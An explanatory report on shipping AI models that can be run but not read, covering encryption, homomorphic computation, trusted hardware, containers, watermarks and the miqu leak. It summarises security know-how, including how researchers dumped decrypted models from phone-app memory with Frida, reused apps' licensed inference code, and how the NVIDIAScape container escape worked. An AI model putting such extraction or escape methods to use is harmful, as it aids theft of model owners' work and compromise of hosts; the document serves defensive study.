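# Distributing AI models that can be run but not read: what encryption and containers protect, and what they leave open

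## What is shipped, who holds it and why it must be decrypted to run

A trained AI model consists of weights, a very large set of numbers learned in training, and an architecture, which describes how to combine them. Anyone who has both can run the model, alter it or pass it on. Developers who want to earn money from a model or keep some say over its use therefore guard the weights, usually by keeping the model on servers they control. Some customers cannot work with a model on someone else's servers. For them, a developer can encrypt the model, or pack it with its software in a container, and deliver it in a form that accepts inputs and returns outputs while its weights stay unreadable. This is called black-box distribution. The provider owns and ships the model, the recipient receives and runs it, and the host is the machine it runs on, including the operating system and the administrators.

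### Between publishing the weights and renting out access

Most models reach their users in one of two ways, which *OML* (Cheng, Contente and colleagues, 2024) compares. A provider can keep the model on its own servers and offer access over the internet. It then sees every request, and it can filter answers or replace the model without asking anyone. Or it can publish the weights, as Meta has done with its Llama models. Anyone can then inspect and retrain the model, and the provider has no technical means of recalling it. Black-box distribution puts the model where the recipient wants it and tries to keep it as secret as it would be on the provider's servers.

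Cheng and colleagues compare a model that can be run but not read to compiled software, which people run without having the source code. But people often take compiled software apart. If a provider ships a readable model with a licence check in front of it, the recipient can find the code that performs the check, delete it and have the original model. The provider would ideally ship what cryptographers call a "virtual black box", a program from which its holder can compute nothing beyond what its inputs and outputs already reveal, as *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) explains. Cheng and colleagues prove that a sufficiently strong method of scrambling programs would make controlled distribution possible, but they rate the methods available in practice as weak because these rely only on obscurity.

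Recipients have several reasons to want the model on their own hardware. Hospitals, banks and government agencies hold data that they are not allowed to send off-site, so without a local model they must either break that rule or use something worse. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by the security company Pattern Labs and the Claude developer Anthropic, mentions real-time applications that need the model close to the user to reduce delay. A phone app that must work offline has to include its model.

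### What the file contains and what a processor does with it

A model file in Safetensors, a common format, begins with eight bytes that give the length of a header. The header, according to Hugging Face's *Crate safetensors*, lists each table of numbers by name, with its number type, shape and position in the file. The rest of the file is the numbers themselves. The format cannot contain executable code, so nothing in the file could check who is using it.

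Inference, the running of a trained model, is mostly multiplication. A language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers x. A typical step computes f(Wx + b), where W is a table of weights, b is a shorter list of weights and f is a simple nonlinear function. To compute each number in Wx, the processor multiplies the entries in a row of W by the matching entries of x and adds up the products. A large model repeats this across dozens of layers for every token it generates. Encrypting W with an ordinary cipher turns its entries into random-looking bits, which makes the products meaningless. The computation therefore needs full access to the inputs, the outputs and the weights, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic state.

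The weights also stay exposed for as long as the service runs. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) describes how the service copies them at startup into the memory of the GPU, the processor that does the multiplying, and keeps them there. Every pass through the model reads the weights without changing them. A thief who captures this memory does not need the file's header, because serving software places the weights in large unbroken blocks and reads them in a predictable order, which lets an attacker work out where each layer begins and what shape it has.

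### Where ordinary encryption stops

Security engineers distinguish between data at rest (in storage), in transit (moving across a network) and in use (being processed), as defined in the Confidential Computing Consortium's *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022). Disk encryption routinely protects data at rest, and protocols such as TLS, which secures web traffic, do the same for data in transit. Protecting data in use is newer and harder. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends it for model weights because attackers could otherwise view or tamper with them during computation.

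A model with 70 billion weights, stored at 16 bits (two bytes) each, takes up 140 gigabytes, which matches the figure in vLLM's *Llama 3.3 70B Instruct*, a deployment guide for one of Meta's models. AES, a standard cipher, can encrypt all of the weights with a single 256-bit (32-byte) key. Someone who steals the disk without the key can't read the weights, because trying 2^256 keys is infeasible. The provider can therefore send the encrypted file by any route, even a public one.

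When the recipient starts the model, a program on the host gets the key, decrypts the file and writes 140 gigabytes of readable weights into memory. An administrator who can read that memory doesn't need the key, and can copy the weights over a ten-gigabit network link in under two minutes. A thief who accepts lower precision can copy less data. NVIDIA lists a minimum of 138 gigabytes of GPU memory for this model at 16 bits and 69 at 8 bits. Encryption at rest protects the model against a stolen disk or an intercepted download, but not against someone who already has access to the running machine.

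### Computing on encrypted data

Homomorphic encryption lets a machine add and multiply encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Decrypting the result gives the sum or product of the original numbers. Because neural networks consist largely of additions and multiplications, a machine could in principle run one without ever holding readable weights. There are two obstacles, and the less familiar one is that the technique is usually used to hide a user's data from whoever runs the model, rather than to hide the weights from them.

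Researchers mostly use homomorphic encryption to hide a user's question from the company that runs the model. In *Cerium* (Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues, 2026), the user encrypts a query and the server computes on it with weights held in plaintext. The system isn't designed to prevent theft of the model. *Feasibility of Homomorphic Inference for a Genomic Foundation Model* (Galanopoulos, Provatas and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) states that "Model confidentiality is not claimed." To save computation, its protocol runs the nonlinear steps on the user's computer. The user therefore sees the values between layers and can recover the weights segment by segment with ordinary regression. The paper adds that if the user is allowed to hold the model, running it locally without encryption is simpler.

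The provider can instead encrypt the weights. *Efficient Decoding Methods for Language Models on Encrypted Data* (2025) lists this as the other common set-up, for a model owner who does not trust the server. An encrypted model gives encrypted answers that only the provider's key can decrypt, and the provider cannot give the recipient that key because it would also decrypt the weights. In the version Cheng and colleagues work out, the recipient asks the provider's side to encrypt each input, runs the model locally, and sends each result back for decryption. A hospital that wanted to keep its records in the building would have to send out every query, and nobody could use the model offline. The scheme also leaves the architecture visible.

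The more familiar obstacle is the time and hardware that encrypted computation takes, though this is improving fast. Jayashankar and colleagues processed an encrypted 128-token prompt with Llama-3-8B, an eight-billion-weight model, in 43 seconds on eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs. One such GPU needs 0.02 seconds without encryption, so the encrypted run took about 2,000 times as long on eight times the hardware. Much of the time goes into bootstrapping, a slow operation that refreshes an encrypted number after a limited number of multiplications. This prompt required 5,890 bootstrapping operations. The weights take up about 16 gigabytes in ordinary form and 112 terabytes in the encoding that the method needs, which compression reduced to 982 gigabytes. Two months later, *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reported 21.6 seconds for a prompt of the same length on eight GPUs of a cheaper type.

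Those times cover only reading the prompt, and writing an answer is far slower. In *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding*, Kanpak and Unat (2026) built a system that generates text entirely under encryption. On one H100 GPU, it takes 544 seconds per token to run the smallest version of GPT-2, a 2019 model with about 124 million weights. For Llama-3-8B, they project about 26 minutes of bootstrapping per token, even with a very short context. All of these systems leave the weights in plaintext. Encrypting the weights too would require more computation, because multiplying two encrypted numbers takes more work than multiplying an encrypted number by a plain one. At the present rate of improvement, such systems may become fast enough for some batch jobs, but users would still have to go back to the provider for every answer.

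### Containers, virtual machines and protected processors

Providers have to decrypt the weights somewhere on the recipient's machine and make that place hard to reach, and the places they use differ greatly.

A container packages software with everything it depends on and runs it as an isolated process. NIST's *SP 800-190 (Draft)*, a guide from the US standards institute, defines containers as operating-system virtualization combined with software packaging. A container has its own view of files and processes but shares the kernel, the core of the operating system, with the host. This isolation mainly protects the host and its other programs from the software inside the container. It does not stop a host administrator from inspecting the container's contents.

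A virtual machine imitates a whole computer and has its own kernel. It runs on a hypervisor, the software that divides one physical machine among several virtual ones. Whoever controls the hypervisor can read the virtual machines' memory. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) points out that such an operator sees the weights in plaintext, whatever safeguards the application has.

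A trusted execution environment, or TEE, relies on the processor to protect data and code while they are in use. The Confidential Computing Consortium requires a TEE to give some assurance that unauthorized parties cannot view or change the data inside, or change the code. The consortium counts the operating system, the administrators and the machine's owner among the unauthorized. According to the *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) from ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, the processor reads encrypted data from memory, decrypts it with a key that the hardware keeps from all software, computes, and encrypts the result before writing it back. A protected region that holds an entire virtual machine is called a confidential virtual machine. The weights still exist in readable form, but in a smaller space. Jain and colleagues note that on NVIDIA's confidential GPUs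 this space includes the GPU's memory, where access is restricted but the weights stay in plaintext because encrypting every read would slow the computation too much.

A remote provider also has to know that a TEE is genuine before trusting it with a key, and attestation lets it check. The hardware produces a signed report with a hash (a short fingerprint) of the running code, the processor model and the firmware version. The provider checks the signature against the chip maker's public key and compares the fingerprint with the one it expects. A key broker, a service that holds the 32-byte key, can then release it only if the fingerprints match.

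### Four goals and four adversaries

Providers and recipients want at least four kinds of protection for a model, and an arrangement can provide one without another.

The most obvious goal of encryption is to keep the weights secret. Secrecy fails when someone carries out an extraction, which means obtaining the weights, part of them, or a working copy. This includes a copy trained on the model's answers, which encrypting the file does nothing to prevent. Integrity means that the model in operation is the one the provider shipped, and that nobody has altered the weights, the surrounding software or the computation. Secrecy does not guarantee integrity. For example, a typical homomorphic encryption scheme hides data well, but the Confidential Computing Consortium notes that it cannot by itself show that the machine performed the right operations.

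Control over use covers who may run the model, how often, for what purpose and until when. Cheng and colleagues want the model to require new permission for each query; an expiry date is a looser version of the same idea. The remaining goal belongs to the recipient, who wants some assurance about what it is running and where its data goes. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend that the data owner be able to verify the software and trace the data's path through it, since otherwise the data owner must trust the model owner. This conflicts with secrecy, because whatever keeps a thief from reading the weights also keeps an honest inspector from examining them.

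How hard the goals are depends on who is trying to defeat them:

- An ordinary user has no special rights on the host. This person can send inputs and read outputs, and on a personal device can also look through the installed files.
- A host administrator controls the operating system or the hypervisor, and with it the disks, the memory and the settings. In black-box distribution this is usually an employee of the recipient, who may be acting on instructions.
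- An outside intruder starts with no rights and breaks in, perhaps ending up with an administrator's powers. Provider and recipient both want to keep this person out.
- An owner with laboratory equipment has the machine on a bench, can attach probes to it or measure its power use, and has as much time as the work takes.

ANSSI also counts the chip manufacturer and its suppliers as potential attackers, since they might copy the keys inside the hardware. Attestation cannot protect against this copying because it relies on the same keys.

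In a public cloud, the company that owns the machines and the customer who uses the model are different parties, but in black-box distribution they are often the same, which makes the customer the most capable adversary on the list. ANSSI considers confidential computing (running work in attested TEEs) useful as an extra layer but not secure enough against a hostile administrator who mounts a targeted attack. There is also no agreement on which attacks the hardware should withstand. The Confidential Computing Consortium says confidential computing should address simple physical attacks, such as listening in on the connection between processor and memory, and excludes only long or invasive ones. According to ANSSI, the hardware vendors exclude physical attacks altogether.

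## Encrypted models inside phone apps

Phones are the simplest case in which the recipient of a model also owns the host. The provider, usually an app developer or a company that sells models to developers, ships the same file to thousands or millions of devices, and one determined owner can be enough to expose it. A phone's operating system normally stops apps from reading each other's memory, but owners can remove that restriction by jailbreaking the phone (called rooting on Android). *TZ-LLM* (2025), a design for protecting language models on phones, names jailbreaking as the reason that models stored there can leak.

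### Where the key and the readable model appear

An Android app arrives as a compressed package that anyone can download and unpack on a computer. If the model inside is unencrypted, the theft is already complete. If the developer encrypted it, the attacker must wait for the app to open it. Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Mind Your Weight(s)*, describe the usual sequence in apps that use a vendor's model:

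1. The app starts the vendor's software and gives it a licence file, which usually came in the same package.
2. The vendor's software checks the licence and releases the decryption key.
3. A decryption function writes the readable model into a block of the app's memory.
4. The inference library, which does the arithmetic, loads the model from that block.
5. The app gives the block back to the system, often without erasing it.

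The key is therefore on the phone by step 3, and a readable copy of the model exists from then until something overwrites it. This is why attackers expect extra layers of encryption to make no difference, according to *SoK* (Nayan, Guo and colleagues, 2024), a review of attacks on such models. Sun and colleagues examined a lending app that encrypted each of its models, bundled them into an archive and encrypted the archive too, and they still found the readable models in memory.

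### Sun and colleagues' count of unprotected models

The study covered 46,753 Android apps from Google Play and two Chinese stores. A program searched each app for machine-learning libraries and model files, then measured how random the bytes in those files were. On a scale from 0 to 8, unencrypted models typically scored between 3.5 and 7.5, and encrypted ones almost exactly 8. The program found 1,468 apps that ran models on the phone, and 602 of them (41%) had no encrypted models. Among Google Play apps with models, only 26% encrypted them.

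The team tried to extract models from 82 of the 866 protected apps. They used Frida, a tool that inserts code into a running app, to copy large blocks of memory just before the app released them. They recognised a model by its file format's markers or by its size, since a decrypted model usually occupies a block as large as the encrypted file. If this failed, they tried copying memory at other points, such as the loading and decryption functions.

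The team got only 29 of the 82 apps to run their models. Many of the others were banking or lending apps that required a local phone number or bank account. The team recovered models from 18 of the 29, which is 62%, although the paper reports 66%. Vendors sell the same encrypted model to many customers, so recovering models from those 18 apps exposed models in 347 apps.

The 62% can't be generalised to all protected apps, because the researchers favoured popular models and apps that were easy to operate, and allowed two hours for each. They also deliberately kept their tools simple, so the 11 models they failed to recover weren't necessarily safe. *THEMIS* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) later compared the same method with an improved one on 21 encrypted models from Google Play apps. The old method recovered a third of them, while the improved one, which also traced the app's function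 calls to fill in missing descriptions of inputs and outputs, recovered 90%.

Sun and colleagues contacted 12 large vendors whose models had leaked, and five replied. Two said they had no practical way to protect their models, and one of them was waiting for hardware that could protect them.

### Using the model without taking it

An attacker who only wants the model's answers doesn't need the decrypted file. The app already contains code that passes the licence check, decrypts the model and feeds it pictures or sound. *DeMistify* (Ren, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that finds this code and runs it on inputs the attacker chooses.

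One example is a finance app that lets customers log in by face. The rest of the app reaches the model through two functions. The first opens the licence file, checks it and loads the model. The second takes a picture and returns a result. DeMistify finds such functions by working backwards from the compiled library that does the arithmetic, which has only a few entry points. It groups the parts of the app that call one another most often, then picks out the functions in the group that outside code calls. It also works out the order of the calls and the values they need. It then writes a script, which Frida runs inside the app. The licence check succeeds because the app presents its own valid licence.

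Ren and colleagues tested the tool on 1,511 popular Google Play apps, collected as of September 2021, and got correct results from 1,250 of them (83%). That figure says little about encryption, because few of the apps used it:

| How the app stored its models | Apps tested | Apps reused |
|---|---|---|
| Readable, in a standard format | 401 | 274 (68%) |
| In a custom format | 1,025 | 940 (92%) |
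| Encrypted | 85 | 38 (45%) |

The tool worked on fewer than half of the apps with encrypted models, but it isn't clear that encryption was the obstacle. The researchers examined 50 of the failures and mostly blamed the limits of their analysis software.

An attacker who steals the model file can run the model on any suitable hardware, study it, retrain it and sell it. Someone who uses the model without permission through the app gets answers but not weights, and needs a working copy of the app. This access can still be very valuable. Ren and colleagues point out that an attacker could run the app in the cloud and offer its abilities to others as a free service. No server counts the queries, so the attacker can also collect as many answers as needed to train a copy.

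A provider can keep a model's weights secret and still lose control over its use. The provider can regain some control by making each device obtain authorization online, which lets it count devices and charge for them. Many licences had no such check. Sun and colleagues report that Face++, a face-recognition vendor, charged $50,000 to $200,000 a year for an offline licence with no limit on the number of devices. They also found 60 cases in which different companies' apps shared a licence, including one licence used by 12 companies.

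### Obfuscated code and unusual formats

Developers also try to make the app and its model hard to understand by renaming functions to meaningless letters, stripping the descriptive text from model files, inventing their own formats or converting the model into program code. These techniques slow down anyone reading the app. Renaming did not appear to hinder DeMistify, which succeeded on 88% of the apps with renamed code and 76% of the rest. The tool follows the connections between functions, which renaming does not change.

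Converting a model into a compiled program hides its layers better, but researchers have built decompilers that try to recover them, and *NeuroDeX* (2025) describes one. Even without a decompiler, an attacker can run the compiled model.

The developer of one malware detector in Sun and colleagues' study left the model readable but encrypted the list of more than a thousand app features that it takes as input, so that a thief wouldn't know what data to give it. Sun and colleagues intercepted the decryption function and obtained the list.

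Google's TensorFlow Lite, the most common format for models in Android apps, offers some protection of its own because models in this format can run but can't be trained further. Training needs gradients, which show how a small change in each number would change the result. An attacker can also use gradients to find small changes to a picture that will fool the model. The review *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026) reports that one tool converted 92.6% of 244 real TensorFlow Lite models into a form that provides gradients, and concludes that compiling a model is pointless if an attacker can recover gradients this way.

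### Keys held by the operating system

Anyone who takes an app apart can find a key hidden in it. Core ML, Apple's system for running models in iPhone apps, can manage the key instead. *From .mlmodel to encrypted .mlmodelc* (Pastuszak, 2026) traces how this works. Apple's developer software encrypts the model with a 128-bit AES key and uploads the key to Apple's servers. The phone downloads the key when the user first opens the app. FairPlay, Apple's copy-protection system, handles both the key and the decryption in heavily obfuscated code.

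Pastuszak, a security consultant, worked out the layout of the encrypted file and some of what the phone sends when it requests the key. He could not obtain the key needed to decrypt the file, so he attached a debugger to the running app and called Core ML's prediction function with his own inputs. This let him use the encrypted model anyway. DeMistify automates this method on Android.

Apple's scheme left no key in the app package to find, which Android developers had struggled to achieve. Pastuszak describes no attempt to copy the decrypted weights from memory, so his work doesn't show whether they would be safe there. Hiding the weights from the operating system as well requires protected hardware, which on a phone is slower and has little memory.

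### Watermarks that prove ownership

A watermark lets a model's owner show, after a theft, that a suspicious app contains the model, though it doesn't prevent the theft. THEMIS, a tool by Huang and colleagues, makes a model give a particular wrong answer whenever a picture contains a secret mark, such as a small square in one corner. The owner sends marked pictures to the suspicious app and counts the wrong answers. The check needs only the model's outputs, so it works even if the thief has encrypted the stolen model again. It should also expose a service that runs the model through the original app.

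The authors intend the tool for app stores, which would add the watermark before publishing an app because many developers don't know how. The store has a finished model that it can't train, so THEMIS first rebuilds the file in a form that allows changes and then calculates new weights for one layer directly. Let X be the numbers that this layer receives for a set of marked pictures. Its output is

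Y = XW + b

where W and b are the layer's weights and each row of Y holds one picture's scores for the possible labels. The model chooses the label with the highest score. THEMIS swaps the score of the correct label with that of the chosen wrong one in every row, which gives a new table Y′. It then solves for the weights that would produce it:

W′ = X⁺(Y′ − b)

X⁺ is the pseudoinverse of X, a substitute for dividing by X that gives the closest fit when no exact solution exists.

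Huang and colleagues tested this on three kinds of image model and four datasets. When the store had plenty of suitable pictures, the marked ones triggered the chosen answer 93% to 99% of the time, and accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by less than one percentage point. When only synthetic pictures were available, the rate was 80% to 90% and accuracy fell by as much as 12.8 points, a serious loss for an app that recognises skin cancer or traffic signs. Huang and colleagues would claim ownership of a model if the rate was above 40%, and the rate for unmarked models was well below that. They watermarked 327 of 403 real apps. The failures were apps that resisted repackaging and apps with encrypted models that the tool could not extract.

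The watermark survived three attacks in which a thief trains a new model on the marked model's answers. The paper did not test a thief who retrains the stolen weights directly, on the grounds that the phone format rules out training. That reasoning is weak, because the paper's own tool makes files in that format writable and other tools convert them into a trainable form. How long the watermark would survive such retraining is an open question.

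### Models built into phones, computers and browsers

Recent evidence shows that many of the models Apple and Google ship themselves are unencrypted. In *Breaking SafetyCore* (2025), Guyomard, Mauvisseau and Paindavoine of Skyld AI examined SafetyCore, an Android service that Google introduced in November 2024. The service checks pictures on the phone, and Google Messages uses it to blur nudity. The researchers found its model unencrypted among the service's downloaded files by searching for the four-character marker of the TensorFlow Lite format.

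The file stored its weights as small whole numbers to save space. This makes a model less precise but doesn't hide it, because the file also contains the scale s and offset z that turn each stored number q back into an approximate weight:

w ≈ s(q − z)

With s = 0.02 and z = 10, for example, a stored 60 stands for a weight of about 1. The team rebuilt the model so that they could compute gradients, then used the gradients to make small changes to pictures that caused the filter to misjudge them. They argue that even if Google had encrypted the file, an attacker with administrator rights could have captured the model as it loaded. Most inference libraries are open source, so the loading function is easy to find.

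Google's Chrome browser contains a much larger model. Android Authority's *Google weighs in on Chrome's weights.bin controversy* (2026) reported that Chrome by default downloads Gemini Nano, the smallest of Google's Gemini models, to desktop computers as a file of several gigabytes. Users had already copied the model. A Hugging Face page, *GEMINI NANO EXTRACTED FROM CHROME CANARY VERSION 128.0.6557.0*, gives the folder where a test version of Chrome stored the weights and explains how to run them with MediaPipe, Google's public software. The page doesn't mention decryption. Google has since given developers direct access to the engine that runs Gemini Nano in Chrome, as it announced in *On-device GenAI in Chrome, Chromebook Plus, and Pixel Watch with LiteRT-LM*.

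Apple's devices contain hundreds of small models for jobs such as sorting text messages and predicting when a battery will finish charging. Agyemang, Asante and colleagues (2026), in *Harvesting Apple's Orchard*, collected 1,137 model files and bundles from Apple's system software and from two devices. They found readable weights in 368 of them and no encryption that their software could recognise. They also converted 155 compiled models, which Apple's public tools could not open, into a form those tools could load and run, so the compiled format had made these models harder to use but had not prevented it.

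The 368 include copies of the same model from different devices. The count also depends on a test of short samples from the files. In 43 of the 281 weight files that passed as readable, the sample was a single repeated value, which is poor evidence of real weights. The researchers expect the true number of readable models to be higher, because the samples could have missed weights elsewhere in a file. Apple declined three of their reports, saying the issues crossed no security boundary. Those reports were about a crash and leaked internal identifiers, not the readable weights.

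Apple encrypts some of the files that accompany its larger models. BlueFalconHD's *Decrypted Generative Model Safety Files for Apple Intelligence* provides decrypted copies of files that control safety filtering, along with a decryption script and information on retrieving the key. These files contain filtering rules, not weights. The language model they accompany is far larger than the models in the early app studies. Apple's *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025) describes a model with about 3 billion weights, trained to be stored at two bits each, which comes to roughly 750 megabytes. The largest recovered model that Sun and colleagues listed was 20 megabytes.

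## A model delivered in a container to a customer's ordinary server

A provider can ship a language model to a company by putting the encrypted weights and the serving software in a container image, the file from which a container starts. The company's staff start the container, give it access to a GPU and send it requests over the internal network. Most of the company's employees cannot see inside the container, but the server's administrators can read its memory. A phone's owner has to remove a restriction before reading another app's memory, whereas administrators have this power from the start because they need it to run the server.

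### From the download to the GPU

On a server without protected hardware, the weights pass through five stages:

| Stage | Form of the weights | Who at the recipient can read them |
|---|---|---|
| The recipient downloads the image | Encrypted, on disk | Nobody |
| The key reaches the container | Encrypted, with the key in main memory | Administrators, by copying the key |
| The container decrypts the file | Readable, in a temporary block of main memory | Administrators |
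| The serving software loads the model | Readable, in main memory, sorted by layer | Administrators |
| The software copies the model to the GPU | Readable, on the connection and in GPU memory | Administrators, and anyone who taps the connection |

A key stored inside the image is easy to find, as it was in many phone apps. A safer method is for the container to fetch the key from the provider's key service each time it starts, because the provider can then refuse a customer whose licence has run out. TLS protects the key from eavesdroppers on the network, but the connection ends in the container's memory, where an administrator can read it. The service also can't distinguish the original container from a copy that the recipient has modified to save the key, unless hardware attestation verifies the software.

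As in phone apps, developers who use OpenVINO, Intel's software for running models, have to decrypt a protected model into a temporary block of memory before loading it.

The weights then cross an unencrypted connection to the GPU. Jain and colleagues cite an earlier attack, Hermes, that rebuilt a neural network without loss from this traffic alone, though an administrator has easier ways to get the weights. A careful provider can erase the key and the temporary block after loading, which helps against an intruder who later searches main memory, but the copy in the GPU must stay there while the service runs. Jain and colleagues' tool, CloakLM, scatters the weights across GPU memory to make a raw copy hard to reassemble. They concede that an attacker who controls the host's operating system can defeat any defence of this kind.

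### What a container isolates

Edera's *The Shared Kernel Is the Real Problem in Container Security* explains that the Linux kernel treats a container as an ordinary process with a few extra labels. Some labels assign the process to namespaces, which determine the files, processes and network connections it can see. Others assign it to control groups, which limit the processor time and memory it can use. The labels restrict the software inside the container but not the host's administrator, who can see the container's processes in the normal process list and read their memory like that of any other program.

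Providers can add measures that make a container seem more secure than it is. They can leave out the command line so that nobody can log in to the container, but an administrator can still inspect it with the host's own tools. Signing the image proves who made it but doesn't hide its contents. Obfuscating the serving code slows an attacker down. Providers can also build in an expiry date, but the container normally gets the date from the host's clock, which the administrator sets.

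A container can still keep out people without administrative rights. If the recipient has few administrators and trusts them, an encrypted model in a container may be protected enough. But if the recipient itself wants the weights, the container does not hide them.

### CryptoTensors, an encrypted model format

Serving software reads a model file's header first and then fetches the tables of numbers (tensors) it needs. It can't do this if the file is encrypted as one block, because the header is unreadable. *CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes an extension of the Safetensors format that avoids this problem by leaving the header readable and encrypting each tensor separately.

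For each tensor Wᵢ, the program that saves the model draws a new random key kᵢ. It stores two things:

E(kᵢ, Wᵢ) and E(m, kᵢ)

E(k, x) stands for x encrypted with key k, and m is a master key that the provider keeps out of the file. Someone with m can recover each kᵢ and use it to decrypt the corresponding tensor. Each encrypted item has an authentication tag, a short checksum that depends on the key, so decryption fails if anyone has changed the data. A digital signature protects the header against changes, but the header is readable, so the architecture stays largely visible.

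The header also contains the access policy, written as small programs in the Rego language. The software that loads the model checks the local part of the policy, which might require a particular device. It then sends the header and its measurements of the machine to a key broker, which checks the remote part and returns the master key if everything matches. The user doesn't have to handle keys by hand.

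The provider can also encrypt only some tensors. A hospital that has adapted a public model to its own records, for instance, might encrypt only the parts it changed. In a test on a model with eight billion weights, encrypting a random tenth of the tensors made saving the model about 5% slower. The test measured only overhead, so it doesn't show how much the readable tensors would help someone reconstruct the encrypted ones.

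Zhu and colleagues measured how full encryption affected the size and speed of six Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion to 32 billion weights. Encryption added about a quarter of a kilobyte per tensor, or 178 kilobytes in total for the largest model. Once loaded, encrypted models generated text about as fast as unencrypted ones, but loading took much longer. For the largest model, loading time rose from 21 seconds to 108 with Hugging Face's Transformers software, and from 7.6 seconds to 112 with vLLM, a faster serving program. Zhu and colleagues report an average loading slowdown of about eight times in vLLM, but their own measurements range from six to 20 times.

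Decryption accounts for little of this delay. Loading one tensor of about 300 megabytes took 0.41 seconds, of which decryption took 0.055, and copying data between buffers took most of the rest. At that speed, decrypting the whole 32-billion-weight model would take about 12 seconds. The relative slowdown would probably also be smaller after a restart, when both versions would have to be read from disk. The server stored its models on a hard disk, and no hard disk can deliver 65 gigabytes in 7.6 seconds, so the unencrypted files were presumably still in memory from an earlier run.

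Zhu and colleagues assume an attacker who can copy and study the whole file but doesn't have the keys. They also assume a trustworthy key broker, and don't cover how to protect it or distribute the keys. Those assumptions don't fit a recipient who wants to keep the weights, because the key broker gives that recipient the master key as an authorised user. The software then decrypts each tensor on first use and keeps the readable version in memory.

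The access policy has the same weakness on an ordinary server. An administrator can modify the loading software to skip the local check or to send the broker the measurements it expects. The format can carry attestation reports, which would make measurements much harder to fake, but the experiments didn't test this. A break-in at the key service would be worse than a dishonest customer, since a stolen master key opens every file encrypted under it. A provider can limit the damage by using a different master key for each customer.

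### When the container attacks the host

The recipient also takes a risk, because it runs another company's software on a machine that may hold its most sensitive data. Container isolation is meant to limit this risk. A failure of that isolation is called a container escape. *Why Kubernetes Security Comes Down to Linux Security* (Moore, 2026) defines this as a violation of the container boundary that enables unauthorised operations on the host, such as running code or reading files.

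In 2025, researchers at the security company Wiz found a way to escape a container through the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, the software that connects containers to NVIDIA GPUs. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* explains that whenever a GPU container starts, the toolkit runs a helper program on the host to set up the connection. The helper has full rights on the host, but it inherited settings from the container image, which could include one that makes a Linux program load extra code when it starts. An image could therefore make the helper load the image's own code, which then ran with full control of the host. An attacker needed only a three-line build file and the malicious code, and the host didn't have to be reachable from the internet.

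Wiz reported the flaw, CVE-2025-23266, to NVIDIA in May 2025 at Pwn2Own Berlin, a hacking contest. NVIDIA rated it 9.0 out of 10 for severity in its bulletin of 15 July, which CERT-Renater's *Note d'Information No. 2025/VULN454* (2025) reproduces. The flaw affected the toolkit up to version 1.17.7 and the GPU Operator, a related management tool, up to 25.3.0. NVIDIA fixed it in versions 1.17.8 and 25.3.1, and told customers who couldn't update at once to switch off the helper responsible. The same update fixed a second flaw that let a crafted image tamper with data on the host.

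CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, had recorded no exploitation by 18 July, according to MITRE's *CVE-2025-23266*, the official entry for the flaw. Even so, EGI SVG's *NVIDIA Container Toolkit vulnerability* (2025), an advisory for European research computing centres, gave sites one week to install the fix, apply the workaround or remove the software.

Wiz was mainly worried about cloud companies, where one customer's container could have reached the data and models of other customers on the same machine. In black-box distribution, the attacker would be a malicious provider or someone who had tampered with the provider's image, and the recipient would start the container willingly. The attack did not depend on encrypted weights, and a recipient who inspected the image could have found the malicious setting. Encrypted weights in a data-only format such as Safetensors add little danger of this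 kind, but obfuscated code adds more because the recipient has to run it without being able to check what it does.

Kernel flaws can also provide a way out of a container. Cybernews' *Onslaught of Linux kernel bugs forces cyber pros to rethink security boundaries* cites the security company Depthfirst's count of 5,976 kernel vulnerabilities published between January and autumn 2026. Many of these would be no use for an escape. But AI systems now find such flaws and write working attacks for them quickly, while some Linux distributions are slow to deliver fixes. Depthfirst concluded that containers are no longer a security boundary.

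A kernel flaw doesn't automatically let an attacker escape from a well-configured container. Red Hat's *Fragnesia and friends* describes an attempt to break out of a container on OpenShift, the company's own container platform, using a real kernel flaw from 2026. The writer gained root privileges (full administrative control) inside the container almost immediately but could not reach the host, because other defences stopped him. This was one attempt on a product that Red Hat sells.

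Wiz recommends at least one stronger barrier, such as a virtual machine. A recipient can run the provider's container inside a small virtual machine with its own kernel and block its network access to everything except the key service. These precautions protect the recipient's data from the provider's software, but they don't hide the weights from the recipient, who also controls the virtual machine.

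### The leak of Mistral's miqu model

The best-documented leak of a language model from a customer involved no attack on memory or encryption. On or about 28 January 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted a model named miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, and a link appeared on the message board 4chan the same day. Users noticed that it performed almost as well as GPT-4, then the leading model, on one benchmark. Many suspected it came from the French company Mistral.

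Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed this in a statement quoted in VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*. He said "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" had leaked a watermarked, quantised copy (one with its weights rounded to save space). He described it as an old model that Mistral had retrained from Meta's Llama 2 to start working with a few customers, and had distributed "quite openly".

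The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reported that Mistral apparently had no plans to get the files removed. Mensch joked on the model's page that the poster "might consider attribution". Removing the files would have achieved little by then. In the Hugging Face discussion under his comment, *Might consider attribution*, one user noted that people had already converted the model back to 16-bit numbers several times, which makes it easier to retrain but doesn't restore the precision lost in rounding. Another user was running it on a rented server for $30 a month.

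Encryption might have prevented the leak, depending on what the employee could access, which Mensch didn't say. An employee who had the encrypted model file but no access to the key or the running server would have had nothing useful to post. An administrator could have copied the decrypted weights from memory, though this takes more skill and determination than uploading a file. Encryption would therefore have reduced the number of people able to leak the model and made an impulsive leak less likely. It would not have protected the decrypted copy once someone uploaded it.

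### Tracing a leaked copy

A watermark in the weights remains when someone copies the model from memory. If every customer's copy has the same mark, it proves only who made the model, so a provider that wants to trace a leak has to give each customer a different mark. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, distinguishes marks that an owner inserts from traits that a model already has. Those traits are the same in every copy, so tracing needs inserted marks. Mensch didn't say whether Mistral's watermark differed between customers or helped to identify the customer responsible for the leak.

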